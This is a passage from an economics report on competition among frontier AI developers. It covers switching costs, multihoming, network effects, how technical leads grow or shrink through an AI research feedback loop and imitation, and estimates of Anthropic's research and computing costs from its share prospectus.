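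### What makes switching costly?

For a consumer, the main obstacle to switching may be the assistant's memory. An assistant that has stored details of a user's job, family and writing style can give that user better answers than a new assistant with a somewhat better model. In their work on what they call data-enabled learning, the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright distinguish between learning within one user's data and learning across many users. Learning across users works like a network effect because it improves the product for everyone, while memory creates a switching cost because it improves the product only for that user.

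Users can make switching easier by asking the old assistant to write out its saved memories and giving the text to the new one. Connected accounts such as email are also fairly easy to move, because the user only has to grant access again. A company that owns both the email service and an assistant could make it harder for rival assistants to connect.

Switching takes more work for companies, which may have to rewrite instructions for the new model, repeat their tests and retrain staff. Routing software handles only part of this. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) notes that a router chooses which model answers a query, but somebody still has to review each supplier's security, reconcile different billing systems and measure usage across separate administrative tools. This work discourages multihoming as well as switching.

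Chen (2010), in *Switching Costs and Dynamic Price Competition in Network Industries*, found that switching costs have two opposing effects in markets with network effects. They make a lead last longer because customers cannot easily leave, which helps the market tip. But in what Chen calls the fat cat effect, they also tempt the larger firm to charge those customers more, and it then loses business to the smaller one.

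Suppose the leader has 80 customers and the follower has 20. Each can charge $10 and sell only to its existing customers, or charge $5 and also win 30 new ones. The leader earns $800 at the high price and $550 at the low one, so it chooses the high price. The follower earns $200 at the high price and $250 at the low one, so it cuts its price and grows. In Chen's model of a fixed-size market, low switching costs on balance help the leader, while high ones help the follower.

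### How much do customers switch?

The best evidence comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which combines usage data from OpenRouter with records from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share of OpenRouter's tokens at some point in 2025. None of the ten most used models in December had existed ten months earlier.

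Concentration was nevertheless high within individual uses. The average HHI was between 3,000 and 5,000 in programming, health and marketing, and approached 8,000 in translation. But no firm has locked in the programming market. Programmers who had mostly preferred Anthropic's models moved to xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 soon after its release in August 2025, and Grok has since lost its lead too.

Open-weight models processed about 25 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025, although they cost roughly 90 per cent less than closed models with similar test scores. Demirer and colleagues suggested that the tests might miss differences in quality, or that users might distrust the cheaper models. Users' reluctance did not last, and by November 2026 open-weight models processed most of the platform's tokens.

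Changes in share can overstate how many customers leave one developer for another. Demirer and colleagues compared the use of popular models in the 20 days before and after several releases. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. After its own release, Gemini 2.0 Flash gained users without a visible drop in the use of other models. The comparison cannot separate the effect of a release from that of other events in the same weeks, but the drop in use of the older Claude model was immediate and large.

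The same pattern appears among larger companies. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* cites survey figures showing that only 11 per cent of enterprise teams changed model provider in a year, while 66 per cent upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) predicts that companies with thoroughly tested systems will move more slowly than OpenRouter's customers.

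Evidence that customers multihome, or use models from several developers, is also weaker than it first appears. Fradkin (2025), in an earlier study of OpenRouter, found that applications commonly used several models at once. On Azure, the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25 per cent in mid-2023 to 50 per cent in mid-2025. But most of these firms still relied on a single model for over 90 per cent of their use, a pattern that Demirer and colleagues interpret as experimentation. The Azure figures also count models rather than developers, so a firm that used two versions of GPT would count as multihoming, and most of the widely used models on Azure were OpenAI's.

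In a16z's panel, at least 40 per cent of companies used both OpenAI and Anthropic, the same proportion as in the γ example, where they divided their use equally. If they instead give 90 per cent of their use to their main supplier, and choose that supplier the same way other users choose theirs, a γ of 3 falls only to about 2.8. The market still tips, with a split of about 90 to 10. A small second account does little to weaken network effects, but it makes a later switch easier because the company has already completed the security review and set up billing.

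### Why a growing market is hard to lock up

Anthropic's share of business API spending rose from 40 to 55 per cent between Menlo Ventures' figures for 2025 and September 2026. If only 11 per cent of companies change provider in a year, the explanation is probably growth in total spending. When spending grows fivefold in a year, four-fifths of that year's spending is new. If a supplier with 55 per cent of the market keeps all its existing business but wins only 30 per cent of the new spending, its share falls to 0.2 × 55 + 0.8 × 30 = 35 per cent.

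Some of the new spending comes from existing customers, who will tend to stay with their supplier, so not all of it is open to competition. Still, because the market is growing so quickly, switching costs protect a leader much less than one would infer from the 11 per cent figure.

Switching costs also slow tipping. In the γ model, every user chooses again in each round. If only 11 per cent do so in a year and the market isn't growing, a γ of 3 enlarges a small lead by 5.5 per cent a year, compared with 50 per cent if every user chose again. A four-point lead would then take about 13 years to double. Rapid growth removes this effect too, because new customers can all choose the larger supplier.

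Rapid growth would therefore have let sufficiently strong network effects tip the market quickly. The frequent changes of leader on OpenRouter suggest that γ is below 2 there. The evidence is thinner for larger companies, because Anthropic's gains could reflect either better products or a preference for the supplier that others use. A period when a rival clearly has the better model would help to distinguish these explanations, because new customers should keep coming to Anthropic if they prefer the supplier that others use.

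Lock-in will probably matter more as growth slows. If spending grows by 20 per cent a year, only a sixth of each year's spending is new. This new spending and the 11 per cent of existing business that switches developers together make up about a quarter of the market, which is the share open to competition each year. When spending grows fivefold, that share is about four-fifths. A developer that leads when growth slows could keep most of its customers for years, even if the market never tips.

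## Does a technical lead grow or shrink over time?

Switching costs can protect a leader's sales for a while, but new customers can go to whoever has the better model, so the leader's long-term position depends heavily on whether its technical lead lasts. Economists call a lead that tends to grow "increasing dominance". A lead can grow because a firm improves with practice, or because the leader has more reason to invest than its rivals. In AI, it might also grow because better models do better AI research. Imitation by rivals counteracts all three effects.

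### Learning by doing

Learning by doing means that a firm's unit cost falls as its total past output grows. Suppose the first unit costs $100 and the cost falls by 20 per cent each time a firm doubles the number of units it has ever made. The unit cost is then $64 for a firm that has made four units and $100 for a newcomer that has made one. If each makes 28 more, their unit costs fall to about $33 and $34. Equal sales remove nearly all of the leader's advantage, so the lead lasts only if the leader keeps winning most of the sales.

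Cabral and Riordan (1994), in *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing*, worked out when a lead will grow. In their model, two firms set prices for one buyer after another. Dominance is increasing if the leader is more likely than its rival to win the next sale. They call the stronger form "increasing increasing dominance", in which the leader's chance of winning also rises as its lead grows.

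Both forms occur if firms care very little about future profits, or if they care about them nearly as much as present ones. An impatient leader charges less because its costs are lower. Between these extremes, dominance can fail to increase, as in examples Cabral and Riordan constructed where firms finish learning after two sales. This is probably because a leader with nothing left to learn gains only the price from a sale, while the laggard also gains experience and will cut its price to win the sale.

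In *Learning-by-Doing, Organizational Forgetting, and Industry Dynamics*, Besanko and colleagues (2010) modeled firms that can lose know-how as well as gain it. They found outcomes ranging from a modest lead to complete dominance, sometimes with the same costs and demand. AI developers experience something like forgetting, because skill at training last year's models becomes outdated. They also learn more from training models and running experiments than from selling tokens, so a developer can learn without many customers.

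### Does the leader or the laggard invest more?

An improvement that saves 10 cents a unit is worth $600 million a year to a firm selling 6 billion units and $400 million to a firm selling 4 billion. The larger firm can therefore afford to pay more for it. Athey and Schmutzler (2001), in *Investment and market dominance*, turned this idea into a general result. The leader invests at least as much as the laggard if four conditions hold:

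- A firm gains less from investing when its rivals invest more.
- It gains less when its rivals are already further ahead.
- It gains more when it is already further ahead itself.
- Improvements do not cost the leader much more than they cost the laggard.

The first three hold in many standard models, including Cournot competition between differentiated products with linear demand. The result is most reliable when firms consider only current profits or fix their investment plans in advance. It can fail when firms are patient and react to each other's moves.

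A firm that invests more than its rivals does not necessarily gain market share. Athey and Schmutzler show that it will if sales and margins respond linearly to improvements and total demand stays the same when all firms improve equally. AI doesn't meet the second condition, because better models bring in new buyers. Suppose the leader sells 60 units and the laggard 40. If the leader's larger investment adds 11 units and the laggard's adds 9, the leader's share falls from 60 to about 59 per cent.

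The laggard invests more in the opposite case, when being ahead reduces a firm's net gain from further investment and increases its rival's. Whether this happens depends a lot on how the cost of an improvement varies with a firm's starting point. At one extreme, an improvement of a given size costs the same wherever a firm starts. At the other, the cost depends only on the level the firm wants to reach, as when a radically different technology makes earlier expertise useless, so a laggard gets a larger improvement than the leader for the same money.

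A technical lead in AI can grow or shrink. A pre-training run mostly starts from scratch, so owning the previous model saves little, but the practice problems and software a developer builds for reinforcement learning carry over to the next model. New methods should therefore help laggards, while long refinement of existing methods should help leaders. Athey and Schmutzler cite semiconductors, mainframe computers and aircraft as industries in which laggards sometimes invested heavily and took the lead.

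Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, found several effects in a contest between two firms. One is that the gap between the firms tends to move in whichever direction raises their combined profits. If combined profits are higher with a wide gap, the leader would lose more from a narrower gap than the laggard would gain, so the leader tries harder.

In Gui and Dai's pricing model, two developers together earn $18.37 per potential buyer when the weaker AI model is worth half as much as the better one, but only $5.10 when it is worth 90 per cent as much. If the gap narrowed that far, the leader would lose $12.17 per potential buyer and the laggard would lose $1.10, so the laggard has no reason to catch up partway.

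If one breakthrough would instead make the two developers swap places, the laggard would gain $14.29 and the leader would lose the same amount, so they have equal reason to invest. The technical lead changed hands so often in 2024 that developers probably had this larger amount at stake. Athey and Schmutzler mention later work by Cabral in which a laggard hoping to overtake prefers research unlike the leader's, while the leader prefers research whose results will resemble the laggard's.

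### A simple model of the lead

Let g be the leader's lead in years, meaning how long a follower would need, at its normal pace, to reach the leader's present capability. The lead then changes according to

dg/dt = (a − c)g + r

The first rate, a, is how much being ahead speeds up the leader's research. If a is 0.4, a developer whose models are a year ahead does research 40 per cent faster than its follower. The rate of imitation is c. If c is 1, a follower that is a year behind advances at twice its normal pace by copying the leader. The last term, r, is the lead that the front-runner gains each year for reasons unrelated to being ahead, such as a larger research budget.

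If c is larger than a, the lead settles at r/(c − a). With the illustrative values c = 1, a = 0.4 and r = 0.3, it settles at half a year. If a breakthrough stretched the lead to a full year, it would shrink back toward half a year, and half of the extra lead would be gone after 14 months. If a is larger than c, the lead grows without limit. The table keeps c at 1 and r at 0.3 and starts from a lead of half a year.

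| a | Where the lead settles (years) | Lead after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 1.0 | nowhere | 2.0 |
| 1.2 | nowhere | 3.9 |

In the second row, the lead more than doubles in five years even though the market isn't tipping. A growing lead is therefore weak evidence that *a* has overtaken *c*, unless the growth is also speeding up.

If progress speeds up, a lead that stays the same length in time can also become a larger lead in effective computing power. A half-year lead is a 1.7-fold advantage if the effective computing power behind the best models triples every year, and a 3.2-fold advantage if it grows tenfold every year.

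The equation assumes that followers can copy a distant leader as easily as a near one, which may be wrong if, for instance, they don't understand methods several steps beyond their own. Suppose instead that imitation works only on the first year of the lead, so it never removes more than one year of lead per year. With a = 0.4 and r = 0.3, a lead of less than 1.75 years still returns to half a year, but a longer one keeps growing. A single lucky breakthrough that pushed the lead past 1.75 years could then tip a market that had looked stable for years.

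### How strong is the AI research loop?

Korinek and Vipra's "intelligence feedback loop" is the main reason to think that *a* might be large. According to Fortune (2026), by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, and engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. It puts "closing the loop", when agents could build and train models themselves, at an unspecified future date. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, puts the chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 per cent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

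Faster coding speeds up research by a smaller factor, because experiments also take time. Suppose coding and running experiments each take half of a research project's time. If AI makes coding eight times faster, the whole project goes about 1.8 times as fast, or 1/(0.5 + 0.5/8). The value of a depends on how much better the leader's tools are than the follower's. A follower half a year behind, whose models speed up coding fourfold, works 1.6 times as fast as it would without AI. The leader is then 11 per cent faster with a half-year lead, which makes a only about 0.2 per year of lead.

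The result changes completely if AI also chooses better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew the conclusions. It was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing power as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

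At that rate, a model six months older would be worse than the experts, so a follower would do better to let people choose its experiments. In the example, the leader would then be 3.6 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the follower would still be 1.6 times as fast. A half-year lead would make the leader about 120 per cent faster than the follower, so a would be about 2.5, far above the illustrative c of 1.

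The figure of 2.5 is too poorly supported to serve as an estimate, because eight tasks may not resemble the work of a frontier laboratory and the even split between coding and experiments is invented. The leader may also run out of easy improvements, which Athey and Schmutzler list among the forces that stop a lead from growing. The larger problem is that Opus 5.5 is on sale. If followers can use the same model for their own research, it gives the leader no advantage, however good the model is at choosing experiments.

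A developer that keeps its best model to itself gains an advantage. Rivals cannot use it for research, which raises a, and cannot study its answers, which lowers c. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones. Their staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The motive is safety, but withholding the models would have the same effect on competition whatever the motive. It would also hide the lead, since rivals could appear to be catching up in comparisons of public models while the real gap was growing.

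A developer that withholds a model gives up sales that could pay for research. If two developers have strong internal models, neither necessarily pulls away from the other. The loop could then leave the market with two leaders that have a growing lead over everyone else.

In its share prospectus, Anthropic warns that it will lose to its rivals unless it closes the loop. This is evidence of what the company believes about a, not a measurement of it. The belief is fairly costly to hold, given the roughly $800 billion in computing commitments that Mowshowitz counts. The warning also implies that Anthropic thinks rivals could close the loop first, which would be odd if its own lead were already strongly self-reinforcing.

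### How quickly do followers catch up?

The user-preference scores behind Korinek and Vipra's November 2024 ranking give a rough measure of leads in months. OpenAI's best model scored 1,340, while the original GPT-4 of March 2023 scored 1,186, so OpenAI gained 154 points in about 18 months, or 8.6 a month.

| Developer | Points behind OpenAI | Months behind, at OpenAI's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 37 | 4 |
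| xAI | 50 | 6 |
| Anthropic | 54 | 6 |
| Meta (open-weight Llama 3.1) | 73 | 8 |

The conversion gives only a first idea of c, because OpenAI did not improve quite steadily and users' preferences are an imperfect measure of capability. Anthropic briefly overtook OpenAI a year after GPT-4's release, so OpenAI's original lead was at most about a year. By November 2024, OpenAI led its nearest rival by about four months. If the original lead was a full year and r was zero, c exceeded a by about 0.6 per year. If r was positive, imitation must have been even stronger. AI agents did not yet do much of the coding in those years, so a has probably risen since.

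Knowledge has spread between developers in several ways. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design that underlies today's language models, and published it in 2017. Goldstein and Salib point out that Google, with plenty of money and computing power, then looked like the obvious future monopolist, but OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI before starting xAI. A follower can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation, and gain some of that model's abilities without repeating the research. Distillation requires access to the stronger model, so a developer that sells access to its best model also helps its rivals.

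Goldstein and Salib expect such fast following to continue indefinitely. A fast follower is a developer that reaches a given capability later than the leader and at much lower cost. Their example is DeepSeek, whose V3 far outperformed GPT-4 and cost just over $5 million to train, against more than $100 million for GPT-4. They describe the interval as "just a year", but DeepSeek published its results in late 2024, some 21 months after GPT-4's release. Critics object that the $5 million excludes the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure excludes research too, and that anyone can now reproduce a model as capable as V3 for about $5 million. That is a good answer for someone who wants a copy of V3, but a follower that wants to stay close to a moving frontier has to keep paying for research.

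They argue that the cost of reaching a fixed capability halves every eight months, and that capability rises so slowly with computing power that a model trained with much less is nearly as good. The falling cost alone doesn't make it especially cheap to follow the leader. A model that cost $1 billion would still cost about $590 million to match six months later. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates faster gains in algorithmic efficiency, about sixfold a year, which would lower that cost to about $410 million.

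The second part saves more. If a model's error falls with the 0.05th power of computing, which is within the range early scaling studies reported, a model trained with a tenth of the computing makes only 12 per cent more errors. A developer that waits six months and accepts the extra errors would pay about $41 million. But the higher error rate may be a serious defect in an agent that has to get 50 steps right in a row.

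Cheaper training also does not shrink the lead by itself, because the leader benefits from it as well. Suppose leader and follower know the same methods and both increase their training budgets by a factor of G a year, while algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of E. The follower reaches the leader's present capability after

ln(leader's budget ÷ follower's budget) ÷ ln(E × G) years

The table uses G = 3.1, the growth in training costs that Korinek and Vipra cite, with both estimates of efficiency.

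| Follower's budget (share of leader's) | Lag if efficiency grows sixfold a year | Lag if costs halve every eight months |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 3 months | 4 months |
| One quarter | 6 months | 8 months |
| One tenth | 9 months | 13 months |
| One hundredth | 19 months | 25 months |

These lags stay constant as long as the ratio between the budgets does. A follower that is steadily six months behind would need about a quarter of the leader's budget to keep that lag by training alone. If it spends much less, it must be saving money by copying, for example through distillation, and its position is weaker than it looks because the leader can make copying harder.

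Goldstein and Salib take their six-month lag for open-weight models from a magazine article of November 2024, so it is weak evidence for the lag in 2026. More recent evidence is patchy. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 came close to the leader's score on a general index in mid-2026, but the scores do not show how many months behind it was. According to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), Anthropic said on 2 June that many other developers might have models comparable to its Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without similar safeguards.

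That range is believable partly because a company preparing to sell shares would rather claim a longer lead. But Anthropic made the statement while expanding a security programme, and a short deadline made the programme look more urgent. The earliest date in the estimate was in December 2026. Even if the estimate proves right, a lead of 6 to 12 months is no shorter than most of those in the 2024 table, so it doesn't suggest that imitators have been catching up.

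### Is a short lead worth having?

Goldstein and Salib conclude that any period of monopoly profit will be short. They write that after DeepSeek's entry, a developer could charge monopoly prices only for tasks that GPT-5 could do and no open-weight model could. They compare AI with a hypothetical nineteenth-century railway industry in which the cost of laying track halved every eight months. A competitor could have waited a few years, built a second line cheaply and competed on price.

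The railway comparison omits the leader's continued improvement. A second railway between the same towns can carry the same freight as the first, but a follower that matches an older model must compete with whatever the leader has released since. If the leader stays six months ahead, each of its models is the best available for only a short time, but the leader always has the best model. A lead of a few months could therefore earn the leader most of the industry's profit every year.

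Whether a developer recovers the cost of a model can depend on how long its lead lasts. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to develop and earns $600 million a month above its running costs until a rival matches it, and nothing afterwards. The developer breaks even with a five-month lead, makes $600 million with a six-month lead, and loses $600 million with a four-month lead. A fairly small change in how quickly rivals catch up can therefore determine whether anyone is willing to fund frontier development.

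Spending patterns give the reply some support. Closed models account for most of the spending on OpenRouter but a minority of the tokens, and American businesses spend very little on open-weight models. Buyers pay a substantial premium for something that followers do not yet offer, although part of what they are paying for may be reliability or support rather than capability.

Goldstein and Salib would not find this very troubling. They accept that the frontier firms may be an oligopoly with unusually high profits, but think this could be an excellent outcome because the profits reward innovation and followers soon erode them. They draw on work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, in which innovation is greatest when firms face enough competition to make them keep innovating but can still profit from what they invent. If followers were much faster, each developer would prefer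 to let another pay for the next advance, while much slower followers would let the leader delay its next model and keep selling the current one.

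## What does it cost to stay at the frontier?

Whether a lead of a few months pays for itself depends on F, the yearly cost of staying at the frontier. For a leading developer in 2026, F was probably around $20 billion, about 90 times the likely cost of a typical final training run.

### Final training runs

The final training run produces the model a developer releases. Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the cost of the most expensive of these runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If GPT-4's final run cost $100 million in early 2023, a flagship model's final run would have cost about $1.4 billion by early 2026 on that trend.

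Most of Anthropic's models seem to have cost much less. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetic steps) to train, and that outside estimates had typically been too high. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish credits better algorithms for much of the recent progress and concedes that publishing the figure puts the company at a competitive disadvantage.

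To turn operations into dollars, one can use the formula that Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, apply to other developers:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × hourly rent

Denain and Wu assume an Nvidia chip with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If training achieves 25 per cent of that speed and a chip rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations take 112 million chip-hours and cost about $225 million. Their ranges of 15 to 35 per cent of peak speed and $1.50 to $3 an hour give a cost between $120 million and $560 million.

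Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently. At 5 per cent utilisation, the low end of Denain and Wu's range for it, the same 10²⁶ operations would cost $1.1 billion. If half the operations were reinforcement learning, the run would cost about $670 million, so a limit on operations limits cost only loosely.

Kaplan's statement also covers most Claude models, not all. In a reply on the discussion thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could therefore have used more. The 2.4-fold trend describes the most expensive models, so it could still hold for those.

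### Experiments and failed runs

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took only 9.6 per cent of it. The rest went on experiments at various scales, generating synthetic training data, basic research, and models that OpenAI never released. Final runs also took a minority of research computing spending at two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax (22.6 per cent of $141 million) and Z.ai (12.3 per cent of $216 million).

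Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI is rough. It relies on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors before the year was over. Those documents spread part of the research spending over "multiple years", which Epoch took to mean two. The cost of the largest final run, GPT-4.5's, is also uncertain. Epoch assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour, which gives a range of $130 million to $1.2 billion. Even the top figure is less than a quarter of $5 billion, so the main finding probably holds.

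The cost of the final training run can move in the opposite direction from F. GPT-5's final run used less computing than GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI, while OpenAI's spending on research computing was on course to rise by about 80%, from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Judging F by the flagship model's final run would therefore have suggested that F was falling when it was rising.

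Experiments are a fixed cost, but a developer can largely choose how many to run. It could skip half of them and still release a model, though probably a worse one. In Sutton's theory, this kind of spending grows with the market.

### What Anthropic's accounts show

The best public accounts of a frontier developer are in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share offering, and its amendments. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $0.7 billion, so its operating costs were $17.0 billion. These costs divide roughly as follows.

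| Cost, first half of 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Cost of revenue (mainly serving customers) | 2.4 |
| Research and development | 9.7 |
| Everything else, such as sales and administration | 4.9 |

*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives the first two figures, but describes the $9.7 billion as computing and infrastructure costs for research. That can't be right, because Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investment research firm, puts computing and infrastructure expense for all purposes at $18.8 billion over nine months and $9.9 billion in the third quarter, which leaves only $8.9 billion for the first half. The $9.7 billion is probably the whole research budget, including salaries.

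The reported accounts do not divide the $8.9 billion between training and inference, so one has to work out the split by subtraction. If the entire cost of revenue was computing, $6.5 billion of computing went on something other than serving paying customers. If all of that was for research, the research budget had another $3.2 billion for staff, data and training environments.

Both assumptions could be wrong. Cost of revenue may include support staff and payment fees, in which case research used more computing and less was left for people. That remainder could have been as low as $0.8 billion if research had used all of Anthropic's computing. But some computing probably served free users, and if Anthropic counts that as marketing, research used less than $6.5 billion of computing.

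Still, $3.2 billion is believable. It is 33 per cent of the research budget, and Cottier and colleagues estimated that research staff pay, including shares, made up 29 to 49 per cent of the cost of developing several earlier models. Part of this pay does not require cash. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic's adjusted operating profit for the half was $1.6 billion. The $2.3 billion difference between this and the official loss is largely shares for employees and charitable donations.

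Data and training environments are the hardest cost to estimate because developers buy some and have their own engineers build others, which splits the spending between purchases and salaries. They are a fixed cost, except that a developer allowed to use records of its customers' work gets more of this data as its sales grow.

### Does computing cost rise with sales?

Measuring how much the computing bill rises with revenue fails to separate inference costs from training costs, even though only inference should vary with sales. Anthropic's figures for 2026, reported by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* and by Sacra, show why.

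| Quarter | Revenue ($ billion) | Computing ($ billion) | Revenue per dollar of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.7 | 3.4 | 1.40 |
| Second | 11.6 | 5.6 | 2.08 |
| Third | 17.0 | 9.9 | 1.72 |

Computing spending rose by 32 cents for each extra dollar of revenue in the second quarter and by 80 cents in the third. Cost of revenue was only 15 cents per dollar in the first half, so most of the growth in computing spending came from something other than the cost of revenue.

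One cause is that Anthropic typically reserves capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. In *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) compare Anthropic to an airline that starts paying for leased aircraft when they arrive, whether or not the seats are full. Over a few months, the chips that serve customers are therefore as much a fixed cost as the chips that train models, though the developer can adjust both over two years.

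Higher prices also contributed to the third quarter's fall in revenue per dollar of computing. Suppose the $5.0 billion of short-term computing that Anthropic bought that quarter cost 50 per cent more than it would have under multi-year contracts. At contract prices, the quarter's bill would have been $8.2 billion and revenue per dollar of computing 2.07, almost exactly the second quarter's figure. That probably overstates the effect of price, because the second quarter's bill must have included some short-term capacity too, unless Anthropic's use of long-term capacity fell.

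F can be estimated by considering how much capacity a developer would reserve if it expected to sell very little. It therefore includes capacity for research but not capacity for customers, except any that sits idle because the developer contracted for more than customers needed. Anthropic probably had almost no such idle capacity in the third quarter, since a company with idle chips would be unlikely to pay a premium for more.

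Outsiders can't check this directly. Strauss and O'Reilly note that the filing doesn't disclose how many tokens Anthropic processed, the cost per token, how much of the contracted capacity suppliers have delivered, or how much of it Anthropic is using. Sacra warns that the ratio of revenue to computing is not a gross margin, because the computing figure includes research.

Anthropic's accounts may become harder to interpret. Tully reports that the company's capital spending in the first half was just $482 million, so it rented nearly all its computing capacity, and the expense in its accounts was close to what the capacity cost that year. Anthropic is now also leasing equipment directly, including through $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom. Accountants treat these leases more like investments and spread their cost over time.

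### Reconciling the long-term commitments

Published totals for what Anthropic has promised to spend on computing range from $475 billion to $901 billion. Most of the difference comes from what each total includes.

| Total ($ billion) | Reported by | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| At least 475 | Kahn | Cloud computing |
| 630 | Tully | Seven contracts for computing services and equipment leases |
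| Up to 750 | Kahn | Cloud computing and chip leases |
| About 800 | Mowshowitz | Computing commitments in the October filing |
| 895.4 | Rijo | All purchase commitments and leases, 2 November |
| 900.9 | EconoTimes | The same, 10 November |

Adding the Broadcom leases to Kahn's first figure gives $636 billion, close to Tully's total, although the two may not cover exactly the same contracts. The November totals are larger partly because they include short-term commitments, leases that have not started, and contracts signed after September. For example, Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud grew from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the first filing and the amendment.

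None of these totals is a yearly cost. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026, and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. That is about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, and then about $30 billion a year until 2045. Much of this capacity will serve customers, and the cost of that part isn't included in F.

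Tully reports that Anthropic cannot cancel 70 per cent of the value of its seven contracts, or $441 billion. The binding share of the $900.9 billion total is presumably between 49 per cent, if Anthropic can cancel everything outside those contracts, and 79 per cent, if it can cancel nothing outside them.

A large contract may bind the buyer to pay only a small part of its total value. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's prospectus on a deal under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. That comes to roughly $45 billion over three years, but either company can end the agreement on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is committed to only about $3.75 billion at any time.

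### How much of the cost is sunk?

Past research spending is nearly all sunk, so an existing developer's decision whether to continue depends on how much of next year's F it would have to pay even if it left.

| Part of F | Does it vary with sales? | What leaving would save |
|---|---|---|
| Final runs and experiments | No | The computing, if the developer can cancel or re-let it |
| Research staff | No | Pay, after notice and severance |
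| Data and training environments | Hardly | Future purchases; past ones have little resale value |
| Idle reserved capacity | Only after contracts expire | Whatever another user would pay for it |

Chips are much easier to reuse than a half-finished experiment. A developer that stops training can use its chips to answer customers' questions, as long as it has customers, or rent them out. SpaceX, which trains the Grok models, already rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI computing lies outside the frontier developers, so there are plenty of other possible tenants.

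How much is sunk therefore depends mostly on the rent a departing developer could get for its computing. At a yearly rate, Anthropic's first-half spending was $13.0 billion on research computing and $6.4 billion on staff, data and environments. If a developer with these costs left and couldn't cancel 70 per cent of its computing, it would still owe $9.1 billion. If winding up the rest of the research programme cost three months' spending, that would add $1.6 billion.

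| Share of contract price recovered by re-letting (per cent) | Loss on computing ($ billion) | Total loss ($ billion) | Sunk share of F (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1.6 | 8 |
| 70 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 22 |
| 20 | 7.3 | 8.9 | 46 |

In the autumn of 2026 the first row was probably closest to the truth. Short-term capacity was so expensive that a developer with long contracts might even have rented out its capacity at a profit, if the contracts allowed it. Strauss and O'Reilly write that Anthropic had not yet filed its main computing contracts, so outsiders could not check whether they did.

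Chips would rent for much less in a slump. A developer that leaves because rivals have beaten it can rent its chips to those rivals, who need them to serve its former customers. But if it leaves because demand for AI has collapsed, other firms have spare chips too. The sunk share of costs is therefore high just when several firms might want to leave, which gives each more reason to stay and keep competing. Losses would also continue for years because the contracts last that long.

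Lenders seem to have noticed this risk. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported $36 billion debt deal to buy Google-designed chips and lease them to Anthropic, in which Broadcom would support the chips' resale value for the safest lenders. This guarantee would be unnecessary if everyone trusted the second-hand market. It protects the lenders but does not release Anthropic from its lease.

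### Three estimates of F

The middle estimate doubles Anthropic's first-half research budget of $9.7 billion, which gives $19.4 billion a year. If final training runs took a tenth of research computing, as at OpenAI in 2024, they cost $1.3 billion. That is enough for about six runs of 10²⁶ operations at $225 million each, a plausible number for a company that released so many models in 2026.

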